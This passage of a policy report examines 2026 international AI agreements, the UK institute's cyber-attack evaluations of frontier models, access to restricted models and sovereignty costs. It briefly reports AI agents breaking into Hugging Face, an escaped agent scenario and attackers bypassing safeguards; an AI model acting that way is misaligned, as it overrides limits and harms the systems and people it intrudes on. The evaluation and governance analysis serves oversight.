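| Call for Control, 21 September 2026 | 20 countries and the European Commission (Finnish list, 21 September) | None: "call for" | Low: "sufficient access" | None yet: "explore creating" |
| Paris Call, 9 November 2026 | Nine states and nine companies (Dutch list, 10 November); six states and ten companies (Canadian list) | Political only: "commit" | Low, with a few exact promises | None at international level: "recognize the role" |

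### The Paris Call, promise by promise

Unlike the leaders who issued the Call for Control, the Paris signatories made promises of their own. The Dutch government classifies their text as a "diplomatic statement", and nothing in it creates a legal duty. A political promise can still be useful if others can check whether the signatories kept it.

#### A common framework for evaluation

Governments, researchers and developers promised to establish a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. They want it to concentrate on cyberattacks, on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and on loss of control. They gave nobody the job of writing it. They only "recognize the role" that existing networks, including the international network of national institutes, can play in making results comparable. They also set no date, so a government could go for years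 without a framework and still claim to be working on one.

The promise to publish is easier to check. Signatories agreed to release the "non-sensitive findings" of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository. Anyone will be able to see whether the repository exists and which companies have contributed. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* suggests that comparable results would improve on the cryptic warnings companies often give about their own models.

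The word "non-sensitive" is the weak point because the signatories named no one to decide what is sensitive. In practice, that probably leaves the decision to whoever ran the test. If a company publishes only a few lines about a model's biological risks, a reader cannot tell whether it is keeping dangerous information from the public or protecting its reputation. A national institute that had tested the same model could tell, but might not be free to say so.

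#### Accountability

The signatories promised "strict compliance" with safety standards that "competent national authorities" establish or recognise. This leaves national bodies to check compliance, so the value of the promise depends on what those bodies can do. In France, the European Commission can enforce the EU's AI Act against a developer. Britain has no law on frontier models, so if it did sign, it is unclear which standard a company there would have to meet.

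Developers also "commit to disclose model capabilities, limitations, and known risks". Readers can check whether a company has published these disclosures, but only someone with good access to the model can judge whether they are complete.

The companies attached conditions to that access. They will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and in ways "consistent with existing practices and arrangements". The French presidency's summary, as reported in ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), omits these conditions, which makes the promise sound much stronger than it is. Anthropic, which had reportedly withheld a model from the British institute in September, could probably do so again without clearly breaking the promise, by arguing that a test was not appropriate or that its existing arrangements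 did not cover it.

The signatories also promise to build mechanisms that can shut a model down, including during training and internal use. This is one of the more valuable parts of the text, given the Hugging Face break-in, and both OpenAI and Hugging Face signed it. A developer could demonstrate its shutdown mechanism to an inspector, but the signatories gave no inspector the right to request this.

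The promise covers only operations "within their control", so it excludes copies of open-weight models that other people download and run themselves. Developers only "acknowledge" the danger that users will remove the safeguards from these models.

Governments promised less than companies did. They "recognize the need" for laws that make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage, including across borders, but no government committed to introducing a bill. Voters and members of parliament can still ask what their governments have done about it.

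#### Incident reporting

On information sharing, the signatories of the Paris Call "recognize the value" of agreeing how to classify incidents and of sharing timely information about serious ones. They would also explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help". They did not define a serious incident, set a deadline for reporting one or name anyone to receive the reports. A company that kept quiet about an escaped AI agent for a month would therefore not break any rule in the Call.

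In their one definite promise here, governments "commit to offer secure and confidential channels" for whistleblowers to report systemic risks without fear of retaliation. Employees and journalists don't need access to a model to check whether such a channel exists in Ottawa or The Hague. Along with the public repository, these channels will probably give the best early evidence of whether the signatories intended to honor the agreement.

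### The criticism that the Paris Call lacks teeth

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) has said the Paris Call lacks teeth. Stanciuc also notes that the signatories agreed on no shared limits on risk, such as a level of help with biological weapons above which none of the companies would release a model. Companies had promised at Seoul to set their own thresholds, but they did not agree on common ones in Paris, with heads of government taking part.

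The wording of the Paris Call supports CeSIA's criticism that it is too weak. Nobody can punish a signatory for breaking it, and most of its promises are too vague for anyone to prove a breach. CeSIA is not a neutral critic, however. Its executive director, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, is a lead organiser of the campaign for binding red lines, so he was always likely to find a voluntary text too weak.

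Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs the University of Ottawa's Centre for Law, Technology and Society, reached a similar view for different reasons. He told Global News that he objected to nothing in the statement, but that it would never work without regulators to follow it up. He proposes domestic regulation, which a government could start on without waiting for other countries to agree on limits. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* concludes only that enforcement and the likely effect without broader support are unclear.

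### Whether non-binding texts change anything

Martin-Bariteau also said that voluntary arrangements had not worked before. This is a claim about the past, and the record is mixed.

Supporters of non-binding texts can point first to their effect on what governments discuss. After a G7 meeting with AI companies at Évian on 17 June 2026, Macron reportedly announced a platform on which some democracies would define common standards (ChannelNews, *Pause IA salue la prise de conscience par le G7*, 2026). The Paris Call followed in November. Its signatories cited the Évian meeting, the Seoul Commitments and the Call for Control as groundwork, and took up incident reporting and verification, which the September appeal had also raised. Ideas do pass from one text to the next, but governments could go on citing each other's declarations indefinitely without turning those ideas into law.

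In an interview with Les Echos, reported in Journal du Net's *Emmanuel Macron appelle à interdire l'IA présentant un risque pour les enfants* (2026), Macron said, "We are creating the beginning of a regulation of frontier AI." He was speaking mainly about a separate charter on children and AI. The French presidency hopes the charter will inform national and European legislation, but so far this is only an intention.

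Older cases show that vague or voluntary texts can help governments reach stricter agreements later. The Vienna Convention was imprecise, but two years later governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, which set deadlines for cutting chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Nuclear accidents offer a closer parallel to AI incidents. In 1985 the IAEA published voluntary guidelines on reporting radioactive releases that might cross borders. After the Chernobyl disaster of April 1986, governments drew on them for a binding convention on early notification, which they adopted that September. They moved so fast partly because experts had already worked out what a report should contain. An agreed way of classifying AI incidents might be similarly useful after a disaster. But the Soviet Union did not give prompt warning of Chernobyl despite the guidelines, so the example also supports the critics.

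Some critics think the diplomatic effort is a distraction. Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a civil-rights group in Berlin, responded to the Call for Control by warning that a world agreement would take years to negotiate while companies carried on as before. He argues in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that the EU and the American government could already enforce existing law, including laws against hacking, and hold developers liable. He is surely right that governments need not wait for a treaty, but it is less clear that declarations slow enforcement. The European Commission's president signed the Call for Control only a month after the Commission's new enforcement powers took effect.

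There is less direct evidence that signatories changed their conduct. FranceSoir's *Paris met en place l’Inesia* (2025) quotes the French government as saying that it founded its national institute in January 2025 in line with the priorities of the Seoul Declaration. The international network of institutes also formed within six months of the Seoul summit. Both steps match what the leaders had signed, but they demanded little of governments, and France was about to host a summit, which may have given it another reason to act.

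Companies provide a better test because the Seoul Commitments came with a deadline. The number of AI companies with risk-management frameworks more than doubled in 2025, according to the Rapport international sur la sécurité de l'IA's *Publication de la deuxième mise à jour clé du rapport international* (2025), an announcement from the international panel of experts that Yoshua Bengio chairs. The timing is consistent with a response to Seoul, but in the same year the EU published a code of practice that included such frameworks and California passed a law requiring large developers to publish them, so the commitments can account for only part of the increase.

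The panel also found that it was uncertain how well the frameworks work in practice. Skilled attackers could still get past models' safeguards about half the time within ten attempts. OpenAI had signed the Seoul Commitments two years before its agents broke into Hugging Face. This doesn't prove that the frameworks are useless, since nobody knows what would have happened without them.

Non-binding texts have probably helped bring about new institutes and the publication of safety frameworks, so the claim that they achieve nothing looks too strong. It is much harder to find a company that held back a model because of a declaration, or a government that accepted scrutiny it would otherwise have refused.

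### The demand for binding red lines

On its website, *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, the Red Lines campaign urges governments to go much further and reach an international agreement "with robust enforcement mechanisms" by the end of 2026. Maria Ressa, a Nobel Peace Prize laureate, announced the campaign at the United Nations on 22 September 2025. Segerie leads it with Niki Iliadis of The Future Society, a policy organisation.

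The campaign defines a red line as a prohibition on a use or behaviour of AI that is too dangerous to allow under any circumstances. Its examples include bans on handing nuclear launch decisions to an AI system and on the uncontrolled release of agents that could disrupt critical infrastructure through cyberattacks.

Such an agreement would score high on all three dimensions because it would bind states, set "clear and verifiable" limits and give outsiders real authority. Iliadis said at the launch that the agreement would probably need a new international institution to define the limits, supervise compliance and intervene when someone crossed one. ABC Color's *Premios Nobel y científicos piden una institución internacional para poner límites* (2025) reports that the coalition also wants developers to prove that their systems are safe before selling them, as the makers of medicines must.

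By the end of July 2026 the campaign had the support of more than 300 prominent people and 90 organisations, up from about 200 and 70 at its launch. Supporters include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. The support spans companies and countries, but none of the supporters can commit a state, because the heads of state and ministers among them have left office.

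The organisers argue that red lines are feasible because they are the least that states could agree on, and because even rivals want to avoid disasters that cross borders. This is plausible for the general aim, but the campaign does not endorse any particular red line and leaves the definitions to later talks between scientists and diplomats. Governments have so far avoided such precise definitions in their declarations, and these may well be the hardest part to negotiate.

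In early December 2026, a month before the campaign's deadline, governments have not met its demand. None of the year's three declarations contains an enforceable prohibition. The closest step toward the institution Iliadis described is the Call for Control's suggestion that UN members explore one. Even an on-time response to Guterres's appeal in Bridgetown could come almost eleven months after the campaign's deadline.

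## Technical capacity: who can test advanced models

Any limit on dangerous AI, whether in a national law or a treaty, depends on someone being able to tell when a model has crossed it. Few governments can do this for the newest models. Technical capacity is the ability to test an advanced model well enough to judge its risks, and it has five parts:

- skilled staff, who can design a test and notice when it has gone wrong
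- computing power, to put a model through many long attempts
- access to the model, ideally before release and with its safeguards switched off
- secure handling of secrets, such as unreleased products and working methods of attack
- speed, to finish before the developer releases the model

The argument for national institutes is that a proper test needs all five of these parts at once. Companies and security agencies hold much of what testers need, and they share it more readily with a government they trust than with an international body open to every state. By this argument, a government that wants to test models soon should build its own capacity first and leave international arrangements for later. Sunak reasoned similarly in 2023.

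The conclusion depends on whether an ordinary government can assemble and keep all five parts, a question the argument leaves out. Britain has come closest, and its tests of one model in spring 2026 are the best evidence of what a national institute can do.

### The British tests of Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it judged too good at hacking for general release. Six days later, the UK's AI Security Institute published its own test results. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports two kinds of test. The simpler kind is a capture-the-flag challenge, in which a model must exploit a weakness in a computer system to retrieve a hidden "flag". Mythos Preview succeeded at expert-level challenges 73% of the time, whereas no model could complete them before April 2025.

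The harder test, "The Last Ones", simulated an attack on a company network. The attack has 32 steps, from first looking around the network to taking it over completely, and the institute estimates that a person would need 20 hours to finish it. The model could use up to 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a language model reads and writes, in each attempt. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of its 10 attempts, and it got through 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

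In May the institute tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts. According to the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, this version also completed "Cooling Tower", a simulated network with industrial equipment, in 3 of 10 attempts, which the earlier version had failed to do. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts.

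Real attackers would usually face more resistance than the model did in this test. The institute had already given the model initial access to the network, nobody was defending the network, and there was no penalty for setting off alarms. The testers therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own. They could not say how it would do against a well-defended one.

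By December the institute had tested newer models on a network called Zero Energy. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* explains that this network had stronger security than the earlier one and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) lists important caveats. The testers had disabled the models' safeguards and one of the Windows protections, and no security team was there to respond. A mistake in the router's settings also made protected services easier to reach than the testers had intended. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre, the British agency that had helped review the network's design, warned against treating the result as proof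 that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation.

### What ten attempts can show

Three successes in ten attempts do not mean that Mythos Preview's true success rate was 30%. Ten tosses of a fair coin come up heads three times or fewer about 17% of the time, and a model's results can vary by luck in the same way. A 95% confidence interval shows which success rates are reasonably compatible with the result. The Wilson interval is a common choice for small samples:

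(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1−p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed share of successes, n is the number of attempts, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With p = 0.3 and n = 10, the centre of the interval is about 0.356 and the margin is about 0.248, so the range is roughly 11% to 60%. For 6 successes in 10, the range is roughly 31% to 83%. The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed.

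The two ranges overlap a good deal, so this test alone is weak evidence that the newer version was better. If the nine successes fell at random among the twenty attempts, the two versions would end up at least three apart about 37% of the time. Only the newer version finished Cooling Tower, which makes an improvement more likely. A hundred attempts would have given a much narrower range. Thirty successes in a hundred, for example, would put it at about 22% to 40%.

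Ten attempts can be enough to show that a model can carry out the attack, because a single success proves it. A real attacker can also try again after failing. Even if the true success rate is only 11%, ten independent attempts have about a 69% chance of producing at least one success. But a model that fails all ten could still have a true success rate as high as 28%, so a minister should not take ten failures as proof of safety.

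A second government could learn a lot from the British results without testing anything itself. In April, they showed that one model could complete a long attack on a weak network and was well ahead of the next best model on the same test. That was reason enough for a government to tell hospitals and power companies to update their systems. Liz Kendall, then Britain's technology secretary, said that many countries were "extremely interested" in learning from the institute, according to ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026).

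But without the model, the second government could not repeat the attempts or test its own networks against it. It would also have struggled to spot an error like the one in Zero Energy's router if the British testers had missed it or not reported it. The April figures went out of date within weeks, when a newer version of the same model did better. The British government also sees results first. Burnham received the Zero Energy findings before the public did, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli*.

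Governments can sometimes learn about advanced capabilities without access to restricted models. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) notes that sceptics pointed to GPT-5.5, which matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking tests. A government without access to Mythos could have learned something about the same level of ability by testing GPT-5.5, although a company's safeguards can hide what its model can do.

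### Who had access to Mythos

Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic let organisations it had chosen use Mythos Preview to find and repair weaknesses in their own software. The first group was 12 American technology companies and 40 other organisations (The Decoder, *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*). By June, roughly 200 organisations had access, including the US government (Constantin, 2026, *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*).

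The British institute tested the model before its launch. As of 1 June, the British government was the only body outside the United States known to have had access, according to Mediafax's *Anthropic oferă UE acces la Mythos*. In April, Politico asked officials at eight national cybersecurity agencies in Europe about their contact with Anthropic. The Decoder reports that only Germany's BSI confirmed it was in talks, and that these had not led to a test. The other seven agencies may never have asked for access, so their lack of it doesn't show that Anthropic refused them.

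At the end of May, European Commission officials planned to request access to Anthropic's Mythos model at meetings in San Francisco, according to Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reports that within days Anthropic had decided to admit ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, to Project Glasswing. The two sides still had to agree on terms. One difficulty was how much access Anthropic might gain to European systems while ENISA used the model, according to Mediafax.

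On 12 June the American government ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two newer models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Fable 5 was a version of Mythos that Anthropic had blocked from hacking tasks, and the British institute had helped to test its safeguards before launch. Anthropic switched both models off for all customers because it could not otherwise be sure of complying. No American government had ever restricted foreign access to an AI model so broadly, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Anthropic shuts down Mythos access after sweeping U.S. order*. Some early users kept access to Mythos Preview, but the order cut off ENISA, Constantin reports.

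The US government soon relaxed the order, first for Americans. On 26 June Anthropic said selected American companies and agencies could use Mythos 5, and on 1 July Fable 5 returned to users worldwide, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). ENISA was testing Mythos 5 by 10 September, more than three months after Anthropic's offer. By then Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1, which neither ENISA nor the British institute received, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026).

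| Body | Mythos Preview, April | Mythos 5 and Fable 5, June | Mythos 5.1, September |
|---|---|---|---|
| US government | Had access | Selected agencies had Mythos 5 from late June | The Financial Times reports access for US bodies comparable to the British institute |
| British AI Security Institute | Tested it before launch | Helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch | No access before launch |
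| ENISA (EU) | Not among the bodies known to have access | Offer in late May; testing Mythos 5 by 10 September | No access |
| BSI (Germany) | In talks in April, without a test | — | No access at launch |

Britain's access to new models got worse before it improved. On 22 September Anthropic and OpenAI released several more models, and Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to withhold them from the British institute until American officials had finished testing. A senior US official told Politico that this had been the policy for "every new frontier model", according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. If so, the policy still allowed some early British testing, because the institute had examined GPT-6 Astra before its public release that month.

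On 12 October Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute would again be able to test leading models before release. He had lobbied for the change and credited a summit with King Charles III for bringing ministers and technology executives together, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. The institute was already testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Narayan did not list all the models it had received. Asked whether the access would last, he said a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

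### Whether companies trust governments more

Events in April 2026 fitted the claim that companies prefer to share secrets with a government they trust. Anthropic gave its most sensitive model to a British institute it already knew, while most European agencies learned little about the model. In an older case that also fits the claim, the United States rejected a proposed way of checking compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention, partly because it feared exposing companies' proprietary information (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, *Governing dual-use technologies*, 2024).

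By September the American government was influencing which foreign testers its companies could trust. The British institute lost access despite years of experience with Anthropic's models and no reported leaks. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation, argues that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset and may see foreign institutes as an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. He called any British strategy that relies on the AI institute beyond the next two years "unserious", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. The October agreement counts against the strongest version of his view, but it has lasted less than two months.

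ENISA's experience also weakens the claim that a tester has to be national. The agency serves 27 countries and has received OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber and GPT-6 Astra as well as Mythos 5, according to *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* (Newman, 2026). But ENISA is a vetted agency of states that are mostly American allies. A body open to every UN member, including Russia and China, would alarm companies far more, and no such body has yet asked to test a restricted model.

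An obvious remedy for unreliable access is to make access compulsory. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) notes that the British institute still relies on companies' goodwill. The Next Web reports that Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, said after the Mythos 5.1 decision that such an institute "has no teeth". He wants governments to require independent tests.

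The EU has tried something close to this. Before its new enforcement powers took effect in August, a Commission spokesperson said that it would use them to secure access to Mythos "if needed", according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. ENISA got access about five weeks after the powers took effect, though the EU still did not get Mythos 5.1. The timing suggests that the powers may have helped, but the White House had also eased its restrictions by then, and the Commission publicly credited "constructive engagement".

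A government's legal right to test models works best when developers want to sell in its country. Britain could ban the sale of untested models to British customers, but it could not easily obtain a model that was never offered there or that American export rules kept in the United States. Even the United States relies on consent for much of its testing, since the White House's framework for testing models' hacking skills is voluntary, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*. But the US government can order American companies to cut off foreigners' access, and no other government can do this to Anthropic or OpenAI.

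### The cost of testing

Almost any government could afford to run an existing test, although critics of national institutes say that most states cannot afford the institutes themselves. Help Net Security reports that a typical run of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy took 15.4 hours and cost $168 in computing, while GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429. Ten runs at the lower price would cost about $1,700.

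Creating a useful test is the expensive part. To build the Zero Energy network, the institute worked with SpecterOps, an American security company, and it could ask the country's own cyber agency for advice. It planned to use the network for several months, but the OpenAI models beat it as soon as the institute tried them, according to TRT Haber. In February 2026, the AI Security Institute estimated that the length of hacking tasks models can complete had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. A state therefore needs enough money to keep replacing its tests, which the well-funded British institute can do for now.

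Staff are also hard to recruit because governments pay less than AI companies. Cavanaugh and Camilleri argue that the British institute has attracted top technical people despite paying less. Lower pay therefore need not prevent recruitment, at least where the work is interesting and the employer has a good reputation. But London has unusually many AI researchers, partly because Google DeepMind has its headquarters there. A ministry in a country without a large AI industry would have to persuade specialists to accept lower pay and probably to move there from abroad.

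A state with little money can still do useful work, so testing does not always need all five parts. France's institute advises evaluators with limited resources to work out first which decision a test will inform and what result would change it. They can then start with light tests and go deeper only if these turn up something worrying. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) includes this advice and new shared guidance on making tests comparable. A country could, for example, check how well a chatbot's safeguards work in its own language, which British testers may never do.

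Governments can test open-weight models without the developer's permission, because anyone can download them. The AI Security Institute found that two leading ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. A government could therefore test open models to get a fair idea of what the best closed models could do some months earlier. That helps with preparing defences, but it comes too late to inform a decision on whether a company should release its newest model.

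Published results cannot fully make up for a government's weak testing capacity. Canada's institute wants evaluators to be as open as possible about how they work but to withhold sensitive material, such as test data on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons or new ways around a model's safeguards. This is sensible, because publishing such material could help an attacker, but it means that a government relying on others' reports will learn least about the most dangerous risks.

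### Two international bodies with expertise

The International AI Safety Report grew out of the "State of the Science" report that governments agreed to at Bletchley. About 100 experts contribute to it under Yoshua Bengio, and some 30 countries and several international organisations nominate members of its advisory panel. The first full edition appeared in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. The report shows that experts can judge technical evidence without belonging to one national team.

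Unlike an institute, the International AI Safety Report reviews other people's research and does not test models itself. Its writers can therefore work without unreleased models or much computing power, and they handle few secrets. The report's 2025 figure for how often attackers get past safeguards, for example, came from other people's tests. Its writers found an annual report too slow and have added shorter updates between editions. If the British institute, which serves as the report's secretariat, closed, another government or organisation could take over the administration, but the report would also lose one of the best public sources of test results.

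The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is a stronger counterexample, because its staff inspect nuclear sites themselves. States founded it in 1957, and it has 178 members. Its director general oversees how it recruits and trains inspectors, who check whether countries are secretly building nuclear weapons. Their findings go to a board of 35 states, which can refer a suspected breach to the UN Security Council, according to Wasil and colleagues. Like the British institute, the agency cannot punish anyone itself.

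An international body can employ experts and send them into some of the most secret industrial sites. The IAEA's standard agreement with states helps make this acceptable by obliging the agency to protect commercial secrets and letting a government object to particular inspectors. The agency still draws on national expertise by sending many of the samples its inspectors collect to a network of laboratories in member states.

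In Iran, the inspectors were good at checking nuclear sites they knew about but much less good at finding hidden ones. An Iranian opposition group, not the agency, exposed the country's secret nuclear work in 2002. Inspectors then examined the sites and found that Iran had broken its obligations. They later monitored Iran's 2015 agreement to limit its programme and confirmed that Iran at first kept complying even after the United States withdrew in 2018.

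*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the comparison say that AI is digital and hard to detect, that private companies develop it, and that it changes quickly and unpredictably. The difficulty of detection mainly affects the search for secret models, and matters less when companies hand over their models for testing, as the British institute relies on them to do. The pace of change is a bigger obstacle for an international tester. Nuclear inspectors can use a good method of measuring uranium for many years, while the British institute's hardest hacking test was outdated after its first use. A body that needed approval from dozens of governments for each new test would soon fall behind, though states could leave such decisions to its technical staff.

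Trust may be harder to arrange. In a study included in Hatz's review, Jeffrey Ding examined American efforts to share nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. He found that the more complex technologies required close technical cooperation and considerable trust, because each side risked exposing sensitive information. National bodies can also leak secrets. Another work in the review, by Toby Ord, describes how Soviet spies infiltrated the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bomb.

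The nuclear cases therefore contradict the claim that expert testers must be national, but they partly support building national capacity first. Governments had to negotiate the IAEA's access before its inspectors could start work, and no state has yet offered an international body similar access to AI models. A national institute can start work as soon as companies agree to give it access.

A treaty would not make access permanent. Under New START, a treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, each country sent its own inspectors to the other's sites. Russia halted the inspections in August 2022. The United States formally accused it of breaking the treaty in January 2023, and Russia suspended its participation the next month. By contrast, when Anthropic kept Mythos 5.1 from the British institute, Britain could appeal only to a voluntary agreement.

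## Sovereignty: what states keep and what they give up

A treaty might have given Britain a legal right to test Mythos 5.1, but it would also have imposed duties. One argument for national institutes is that a government can hire its own testers without taking on such duties. On this view, an institute protects a state's sovereignty and a binding agreement reduces it. Whether that is true depends on which of several meanings of sovereignty people have in mind.

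### Four senses of the word

Stephen Krasner, an American political scientist, distinguished four meanings of sovereignty in a book of 1999. Krasner (2001), in *Rethinking the sovereign state model*, defines them again:

- International legal sovereignty is recognition by other states as an independent country that can make agreements.
- Vattelian sovereignty, named after an eighteenth-century Swiss jurist, is freedom from outside authority. A state has it when no foreign body has authority inside its borders.
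- Domestic sovereignty is a government's authority at home, together with its actual ability to control what people do there.
- Interdependence sovereignty is the ability to control what crosses the border, including goods, money, people and ideas.

A state can have some kinds of sovereignty without the others. Somalia in the late 1990s could not regulate its own borders, but this alone did not put it under anyone else's authority. European Union members control their territory well but have chosen to accept the rulings of a shared court. They used their legal sovereignty, the right to make treaties, to give up some of their freedom from outside authority.

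Advanced AI mainly weakens a state's control over what crosses its borders. People in one country can use a model hosted in another, and an agent that a company runs in California can break into a computer in Canberra without any foreign official claiming authority in Australia.

### Sovereignty cost

When a state joins an agreement, it gives up some freedom to decide for itself, a loss known as a sovereignty cost. The term comes from a 2000 article on hard and soft law by Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal, who also helped devise the scale of obligation, precision and delegation. They apply it to losses ranging from having to accept an unwanted result on one issue to losing authority over a whole area of policy. They consider the loss greatest when outsiders come between a government and its own citizens or territory.

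Delegation makes it hard for a state to estimate in advance how much sovereignty it will give up. Even if a government reads a rule before it signs, it cannot know how a court or an agency will apply the rule ten years later.

Abbott and Snidal expect sovereignty costs to be low in technical matters and highest in national security. A country that agrees to a poor standard for shipping containers loses some money, but one that keeps a promise to limit a weapon while its rival cheats may lose a war. Inspectors could catch the rival, but they would also see the country's own secrets. Frontier models increasingly raise the same problem. Anthropic held back Mythos Preview because of its ability to find weaknesses in software, which is useful to spies and armed forces as well as to criminals. A limit on that ability would therefore also bind a state's own spies and armed forces. Governments also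 have little idea what models will be able to do in three years, so they cannot tell how much they would be giving up.

Concern for sovereignty helps explain why governments have made their AI agreements so vague. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention, for instance, has exemptions for defence and national security, the areas where states would give up the most by accepting limits. Accepting them can still be worthwhile, because security is also where a state gains most from restraining its rivals. The United States and Russia accepted each other's inspectors at nuclear bases for that reason.

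### Testing the argument for institutes

The sovereignty argument is that a government that values its freedom should build an institute and be wary of treaties, for two reasons. It can found, redirect or close an institute by its own decision, so it gives up no freedom. When it joins a binding agreement, it gives up some options and can recover them only by breaking or leaving the agreement.

| Sense of sovereignty | National institute | Binding agreement |
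|---|---|---|
| Legal recognition | No cost | No cost if the state joins freely |
| Freedom from outside authority | No direct cost, though the institute may need a foreign government's permission to get models | A cost if outsiders interpret or enforce the rules |
| Control at home | A gain in knowledge, but in power only if the law grants it | A cost if the agreement rules out some domestic policies |
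| Control over what crosses the border | Some warning of risks | A gain if other states have to restrain their companies or report on them |

The second premise is false if sovereignty means legal sovereignty. A state exercises its legal sovereignty when it signs a treaty, and Krasner considers this kind of sovereignty compatible with any agreement the state enters voluntarily.

The argument is strongest for freedom from outside authority. A state that admits nuclear inspectors lets foreigners judge what it does on its own soil, whereas a national institute gives foreigners no such role. Even here, states lose this freedom by delegating authority rather than through legal force as such. The parties to the Framework Convention will report to a conference made up of themselves, so they give up very little.

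An institute can also be less independent than it looks. The White House reportedly asked American companies to withhold new models from the British institute. Krasner would probably not count this as a loss of Vattelian sovereignty, because the White House gave no orders in Britain. But another government was able to interrupt the most valuable work of a body that Britain pays for and runs.

A national institute informs ministers but usually gives them no new power over companies. A treaty can limit what a later parliament may do. A ban on letting AI systems decide on nuclear launches, for example, would bind governments that might have wanted to allow it. Each state that joined would give up that choice, which is also why other countries would want the ban.

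The argument is weakest on control of borders. An institute can warn that a foreign company's AI agents are likely to stray, but it cannot keep them out. The company's home government has the best chance of doing so, and other states can influence that government only through some kind of agreement. So an institute leaves a state's authority intact, as its defenders claim, but the state may still have little control over the risks it faces.

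### Two refusals in Paris, February 2025

On 11 February 2025, at the AI Action Summit in Paris, about 60 signatories, including France, China and India, endorsed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. The United States and Britain declined to sign. The statement created no legal duties and no new authority, so on Abbott and Snidal's account the signatories gave up almost no sovereignty.

The American vice-president, JD Vance, gave the clearest account of his government's thinking in a speech to the summit that day. He warned that excessive regulation could kill a promising industry just as it was taking off. He said the United States would not accept foreign governments tightening their rules on American technology companies. He still wanted international rules, but ones that would encourage the development of AI.

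Vance's complaint about foreign rules is an odd argument for sovereignty. When the EU regulates an American company that sells in Europe, it exercises control within its own territory, as any state may. Vance was defending the freedom of American companies abroad, which limits other states' sovereignty more than it protects that of the United States.

The British government said it agreed with much of the statement but found it too unclear about how global governance would work in practice and too weak on national security. A spokesman for the prime minister, Keir Starmer, denied that Britain was following the American lead. Britain signed other texts in Paris on sustainability and cybersecurity, and three days later it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

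Taken at face value, Britain's objection had little to do with sovereignty, because Britain was asking for more substance. Sceptics suspected that Starmer wanted to please Washington, and his public statements can't settle whether they were right. His government's stated reason is at least consistent with later British policy, since his successor, Burnham, was calling for an agreement among the G20 in November 2026.

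The United States' refusal of a text that would have constrained it so little remains puzzling. One explanation is that governments worry about what a non-binding text may lead to. In 1975 the Soviet Union signed one, the Helsinki Final Act, mainly to win acceptance of Europe's post-war borders. Dissidents then used its human rights provisions against the Soviet government for years. Nine months after the Paris summit, American diplomats at the United Nations made a similar argument about AI.

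### What the United States objects to

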